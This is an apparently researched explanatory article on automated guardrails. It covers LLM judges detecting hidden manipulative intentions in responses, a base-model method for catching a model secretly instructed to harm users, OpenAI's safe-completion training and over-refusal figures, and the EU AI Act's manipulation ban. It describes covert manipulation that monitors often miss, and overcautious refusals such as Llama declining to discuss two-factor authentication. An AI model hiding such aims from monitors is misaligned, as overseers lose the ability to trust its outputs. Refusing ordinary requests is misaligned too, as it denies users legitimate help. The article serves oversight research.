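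Overlapping categories also make some judges look worse than they are. The label records only the hidden intention that the instructions asked for. If a response from the political set has no political slant but flatters the user, a judge's flag for flattery is counted as a false alarm. This can happen only when the judge may flag any category, so it doesn't affect the 8 per cent precision, which is for a judge looking for one named category. It also can't explain the misses. Even if half of the false alarms GPT-4.1 raised when given no named category were correct, its false positive rate would still be near 10 per cent.

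### When a harmful pattern has no purpose

The word "intention" fits some of the ten categories better than others. Mistral Small's outdated encryption code is a security risk, but a reader would normally attribute it to a mistake. Old programming guides contain similar code, which a model trained on them could reproduce without serving anyone's purpose. Llama's refusal to discuss two-factor authentication looks like the result of overly cautious safety training. A model may repeatedly give responses with bad effects like these without any intention behind them.

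The researchers' instructions supplied a purpose in the test set, but the judges mostly looked for effects. They were prompted to look for vulnerabilities in the code when checking for unsafe coding, and to check whether the response answers the question when checking for excessive caution. The disinformation prompt even defines disinformation as false or biased information that is "unintentionally spread". A judge can apply all three prompts correctly without considering purpose.

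Unsafe coding and excessive caution account for almost 60 per cent of GPT-4.1's false alarms when the category is named. Without these two categories, its average false positive rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and its precision at 1 per cent prevalence rises from 8 to about 15 per cent. When no category is named, excluding them lowers o3's share of missed cases from 52 to 46 per cent. Judges therefore seem better at recognising covert influence than the overall averages suggest, but most of their flags would still be wrong when violations are this rare.

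One could reply that a compliance check needs only the response intent. An answer that calls one brand "Cheapskate Chevrolet" promotes its competitor whether or not the model "wanted" to. This works for brands, political positions and appeals to guilt, because the wording favours some person, product or view. It doesn't work for the encryption code, which favours nobody in particular. (An attacker could plant such a weakness deliberately, but the code would look the same.)

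In doubtful cases, an auditor can swap the brand names in the prompt. If a model recommends Dongfeng for its low price, the auditor can give the low price to Chevrolet and ask again. A model that still prefers Dongfeng is favouring the brand over the facts, though this preference could come from how often brand names appear in its training data. To learn more about the model's own goals, the auditor would need an experiment like Ward and colleagues', in which the sale is already certain.

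An operator can avoid part of the problem by writing separate rules. A bank that doesn't want insecure code should forbid it and check for it with a security tool. Asking what the code was meant to achieve would only add a second source of error.

### Adding a second review stage

An operator can have a second judge check flagged responses before acting on them. Suppose this judge reviews the 10,780 responses GPT-4.1 flagged, and that it has the same error rates as the first judge but makes its errors independently. It would confirm 774 of the 880 real violations and 990 of the 9,900 false alarms. Precision would rise from 8 to 44 per cent, and the two stages together would find 77 per cent of all violations. A third independent judge would raise precision to 87 per cent and lower the share of violations found to 68 per cent.

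Real judges are unlikely to be independent, since language models tend to make similar mistakes. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms and confirmed 95 per cent of the real violations, precision would be 14 per cent. A second stage helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. For the bank, that could be a record of the fund's closing dates, which would show whether a deadline is real.

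Whether even 8 per cent is too low depends on what happens after a flag. At the bank's earlier figures of £2 for a wrong flag and £18 for a miss, sending all 10,780 flags to employees would cost £19,800 in false alarms and save £15,840 in complaints and refunds, a net loss of £3,960. If the second judge checked the flags first, even the one that repeats half of the errors, false alarms would cost £9,900 and the bank would save £15,048, a net gain of about £5,100 before the cost of running the second judge.

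Having the assistant rewrite every flagged response would be cheaper still, at £0.20 each or £2,156 in total. The bank would save up to £15,840 if the new answers left out the pressure. False alarms would then do little harm, as long as the rewritten answers were as useful as the originals.

Later stages cannot recover violations that the first stage missed. If o3 were the first judge and had no information about the categories, 520 of the 1,000 violations would never reach the second judge. Claude Opus 4 would pass on 980 of the violations but also 65,340 compliant responses, so the second judge would have to read about two-thirds of the traffic.

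Another possibility is to deliver the response with a warning to the user. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics as they occur and explains the chatbot's possible objective. They tested it on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the warnings moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than those who didn't. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so it didn't test what happens when eleven warnings in twelve are wrong. Smith and colleagues note that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical in general. The bank's customers might also learn to ignore them.

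### Evidence from many responses

When one response contains too little evidence, an auditor can question the author, as Bot-Mod does, or may be able to combine many responses from the same assistant. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) instructed a small model, Olmo 3 7B, to secretly wish to harm the user but behave helpfully. The model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier, and a filter removed every answer that looked suspicious.

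Amram used a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, to detect the secret wish. The base model computes how probable each answer is after a description of an assistant with that wish, and again after a neutral description. The answer's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and Amram adds up the scores of 30 answers. This resembles Bot-Mod's calculation but doesn't require asking the author questions.

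The study measures success as the chance that 30 answers from the secretly harmful model get a higher total than 30 from the ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The base model scored 0.94. GPT-4.1, which read the same answers and the two possible instructions, scored 0.48.

Even with a score of 0.94, a strict threshold misses many secretly harmful assistants. If the totals for both models followed normal curves with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of ordinary assistants would catch only about 43 per cent of the secretly harmful ones.

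The result also concerns the instructions behind the text, not the response intent. The answers were ordinary and helpful, and Amram could see nothing harmful in them either. A policy on responses would have nothing to forbid in them, so we can infer little from GPT-4.1's failure here about whether it can detect sales pressure that a customer could notice.

An auditor also needs a specific suspicion to use this method. Given six possible instructions, the base model picked the right one 56 per cent of the time after 30 answers, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. A description that mentioned only "a hidden intention" separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one just as well as the specific description did. But it also singled out a model whose instructions openly told it to love owls, so it mostly detected that a model had special instructions of some kind, which almost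 every commercial assistant has.

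## Safe-completions, which judge what an output could cause

Since judges miss many disguised purposes, an operator might prefer a check that doesn't depend on purpose. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which rewards a model according to what its response could cause. It was meant to replace judgments of user intent, which OpenAI's earlier models made from the prompt when deciding whether to help. The method trains the model that writes the response and doesn't add a guardrail. But the training includes a check of each response against a written policy, so the results are relevant to guardrails too.

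### One question in two wordings

A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve harmless or harmful ends. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, working on a school project or building explosives.

Models trained to refuse either comply fully or decline, depending on how harmful the prompt seems. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how o3, which OpenAI trained this way, responded to two prompts asking for the same electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One prompt read like an engineering exercise, and o3 supplied figures and a list of components. The other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused in one sentence.

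Yuan and colleagues call the second prompt malicious, but it is only blunter than the first, with no stated harmful aim. If the decision to comply rests on such slight evidence, someone with bad aims can get a full answer by using technical wording, and a fireworks technician who writes plainly may be refused.

GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, gave a partial answer to the first prompt. It declined to specify currents, batteries or wiring and explained that such details could enable harm. It told the user to follow the relevant safety standards, work under a licensed pyrotechnician and get the figures from the manufacturer's data sheet. It also offered to draft a checklist for suppliers, or a model of the circuit with symbols in place of numbers. Someone without access to the trade would have little to work with. A professional could fill in the symbols, but would still have to get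 the numbers elsewhere.

### How the reward combines helpfulness and safety

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for teaching models to reason about written policies. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. To produce each training example, a model receives a prompt and the policy, then writes a chain of thought and an answer. The example keeps the reasoning and the answer but omits the policy from the prompt, so the trained model has to recall the rules itself. The examples teach three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

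Reinforcement learning follows. The reward for response i is

$$r_i = h_i \times s_i$$

where s is safety, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and h is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response, not on the chain of thought. The table shows how this works for a dual-use request, with invented scores.

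| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation, and where to find approved figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a detail that slightly breaks the policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The third response earns a far higher reward than either of the first two, so the model learns to give partial answers. The fourth shows a weakness of the formula. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, extra helpfulness can make up for a mild violation, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximum helpfulness with strict adherence to the policy. To prevent that in this example, the fourth response's safety score would have to be below 0.75.

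OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which had required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, a response is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. Yuan and colleagues call this "meaningful facilitation". The model may give a broad overview of common car theft methods. User intent still matters in one case, when the user states a harmful aim, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should then refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

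### Comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in the type of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

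The results group responses by the user intent that a language model inferred from the prompt. Other LLM judges decided whether each response broke the policy and rated the safe responses for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Apparent user intent | Safety, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 | Helpfulness of safe responses, controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Higher | Slightly higher |
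| Dual-use | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | Similar | 10 percentage points higher | More than 1 point higher |

The controlled pair gives the better evidence about the training method. It supports the main claim because safety improved on dual-use prompts, where user intent is hardest to judge. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild.

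Much of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts could come from better refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 on the scale and a refusal that teaches the user something about safety scores 2. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that aims for this benefit alone, by making refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a judge rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, both models scored the same on safety for these prompts, but the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

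The safety judges and the training reward both used OpenAI's written policies, so the safety scores could favour the new method. In a more independent test, three to five human reviewers who had not seen the policies compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. For the controlled pair of models, they rated 90 per cent of responses safe after safe-completion training and 87 per cent after refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's response more helpful in 30 per cent, with ties in the rest.

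These experiments don't isolate the effect of judging outputs, because the new training also introduced partial answers, graded penalties and a reward for helpfulness. A model that still judged user intent but could give partial answers might have achieved some of the same gains.

### How OpenAI uses the method in 2026

OpenAI still uses safe completion. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, refers to categories of instruction that "require refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't break the policy. For agents, the tests cover the model's actions as well as its final response.

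A model could score perfectly on this measure by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measures unnecessary refusals. The system card gives these scores for biology prompts.

| Prompts | Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe responses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | No unnecessary refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

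Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 but was slightly less safe. Astra was much safer than Sol, but the share of harmless requests it refused doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra improved overall on both safety and unnecessary refusals, so biology seems to be an exception. Partial answers may reduce the conflict between the two aims, but they haven't removed it.

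OpenAI introduced safe-completions in the GPT-5 system card as an alternative to "a binary classification of the user's intent", but intent has since regained some importance. The Astra tests include conversations about self-harm and violence in which the model has to recognise signs of a harmful aim that emerge over the whole conversation but not in any single message. OpenAI also trained Astra with stricter limits for accounts that seem to pose a higher risk. In cybersecurity, these limits rule out most of the dual-use help that other users can get. Users under 18 have stricter limits in some areas too, because of their vulnerability rather than their intent.

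### The case for judging by effects

A policy can specify an output's possible effect by how severe the harm would be and how much detail the response provides. For example, it can allow an explanation of why some chemicals are dangerous together but forbid quantities and procedures. Reviewers who disagree about why someone asked can still check whether the response contains a procedure.

The other main advantage is that nobody has to read the user's mind. If a response is acceptable for everyone who might plausibly ask, a user gains nothing by inventing a harmless reason. Let q be the share of users with a harmful aim, b the benefit of a response to each of the others, and c the harm that each harmful user could do with it. The expected value of the response is

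$$V = (1-q)\,b - q\,c$$

The benefits and harms in the next table are invented.

| Response | b | c | Value if q is 1% | Value if q is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 6 | 50 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Full answer | 10 | 2,000 | −10.1 | 8.0 |

If 1 per cent of users have a harmful aim, the partial answer is best, and the model can give it without identifying them. A model that could only comply or refuse would have to refuse, and the other 99 per cent would get no answer.

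The best response still depends on q. When q is below about 0.2 per cent, the full answer is better. Information about the user can therefore matter even when the aim is to limit harm, which would justify stricter limits for accounts with worrying histories and fuller answers for verified professionals.

Judging effects requires a forecast, which can be wrong. How much a response helps a harmful user depends on what that user already knows and could easily find elsewhere. The judge that rated severity for Yuan and colleagues had to estimate from the conversation alone how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. People also may not agree much more about effects than about purposes. Sap and colleagues' annotators agreed only slightly more often on whether a post was offensive than on whether its author meant to offend.

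### The case for judging by purpose

The same words can inform or manipulate a user, depending on the context. Suppose a user wants to cancel a photo storage service, and the assistant replies that cancelling will delete all stored photos. That reply is useful information if the user asked what would happen, but it is pressure if the assistant has already answered that question and repeats the warning every time the user tries to cancel.

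The user may decide to stay in either case. A rule against responses that make users stay would forbid the useful warning along with the pressure. The company could instead forbid responses that leave users without the facts they need, but that rule would allow both replies, because the user has the facts either way. The two replies differ in their purpose, which a reader can infer from the conversation. Safe-completion training didn't test this point about response intent. The policy on wrongdoing, for instance, concerns help with harmful acts and wouldn't cover a sales pitch such as the bank's savings answer.

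A second argument, about user intent, is that answers that are harmless separately can together serve a harmful plan. In its account of cybersecurity risks, OpenAI notes that users can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. A check that correctly scores each response alone will pass all of them.

To estimate the combined effect of several responses, a check that judges effects would first have to work out which ones belong together, and often only the plan they serve connects them. Judging purpose also has limits here, because a user who spreads requests over several accounts may leave no single conversation that reveals the plan. Most large projects also involve many small questions, so a check that treats every such series as suspicious will mostly flag people with ordinary aims.

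### "Objective" and "effect" in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act combines both approaches by banning AI systems that use certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

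The guidelines list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
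4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Only the third condition involves a choice between objective and effect.

Under the first limb, an authority has to show an objective of distorting behaviour, which may belong to the provider, the company that deploys the system, or the system itself. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's official purpose, since a company is unlikely to advertise that its chatbot manipulates people. In one of its examples, a provider designs a chatbot to use hidden cues or exploit emotional dependency in advertisements. The Commission treats the objective as visible in the design, so an authority wouldn't need an admission. If the system acquired the objective in training, an experiment like Ward and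 colleagues' might provide evidence of it.

Under the second limb, nobody needs to have intended the distortion, and it need not have happened yet. An authority has to use scientific knowledge and any available information about the system's influence on real users to show that the technique is likely to distort behaviour or capable of doing so. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them to exercise to a dangerous degree. The ban could apply to a provider that only wanted to promote health if it had not taken suitable measures to prevent the harm.

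| | Objective | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| What an authority must show | The provider, deployer or system aims to distort behaviour | The technique is likely to distort behaviour, or capable of it |
| Possible evidence | Design features, instructions, experiments on the system | User studies, records of users' decisions, scientific research |
| Is intent necessary? | An objective is, but not an intention to cause harm | No |

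The objective and effect tests overlap more than the wording suggests. Proving an objective isn't enough, because significant harm must also result or be reasonably likely. A clumsy attempt at manipulation that would fool nobody probably wouldn't be banned. Purpose can still matter when an effect is proved, because one of the three kinds of technique is "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission reads that phrase broadly enough to include techniques that a system picked up from its training data without anyone intending it, but not incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions.

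The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy. Ordinary advertising isn't manipulative just because it tries to sell something. But the Court of Justice has held in consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

### Writing a policy for an automatic check

Article 5(1)(a) would be a poor policy rule for checking responses because it concerns systems, while a guardrail usually checks a single response or conversation. The guardrail can often detect evidence of a manipulative technique there, but it can't detect what the user does next or whether serious harm follows. Its result therefore doesn't prove whether the system complies with the law.

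The harm condition also makes the legal threshold too high for most operators. A company may want to stop an assistant from pressuring users into small purchases, even though the losses would be far too small to count as significant harm. The company could leave harm out of the rule and instead use it to decide which flagged responses an employee reads first. The Commission's factors would suit this, since they include how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible.

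For the remaining conditions, the operator could write separate rules for purpose and effect. The first might forbid responses that use fear, guilt or false claims to get a user to buy. The second might forbid responses that would probably lead a reasonably informed user to decide without knowing the main costs and risks. This standard resembles the "average" person standard that the Commission borrows from consumer law, and the guardrail wouldn't have to predict how a particular user will react. To apply the second rule, the guardrail would need information about the product's actual costs and risks. It should also report which rule a response broke, because removing a scare tactic doesn't add the facts a response left out.

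To measure actual effects, the operator could give some users a neutral response and others the assistant's usual one, then compare what they decide. If 12 per cent bought after the neutral response and 18 per cent after the usual one, about 280 users in each group would be enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. A rise from 12 to 13 per cent would need about 8,700 in each. Even a clear rise wouldn't prove distortion, because better information can also persuade people to buy, so the operator would have to ask buyers whether they understood the costs and risks. Counting the guardrail's flags can't replace such a study, because Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues poorly predict what people go on to do.
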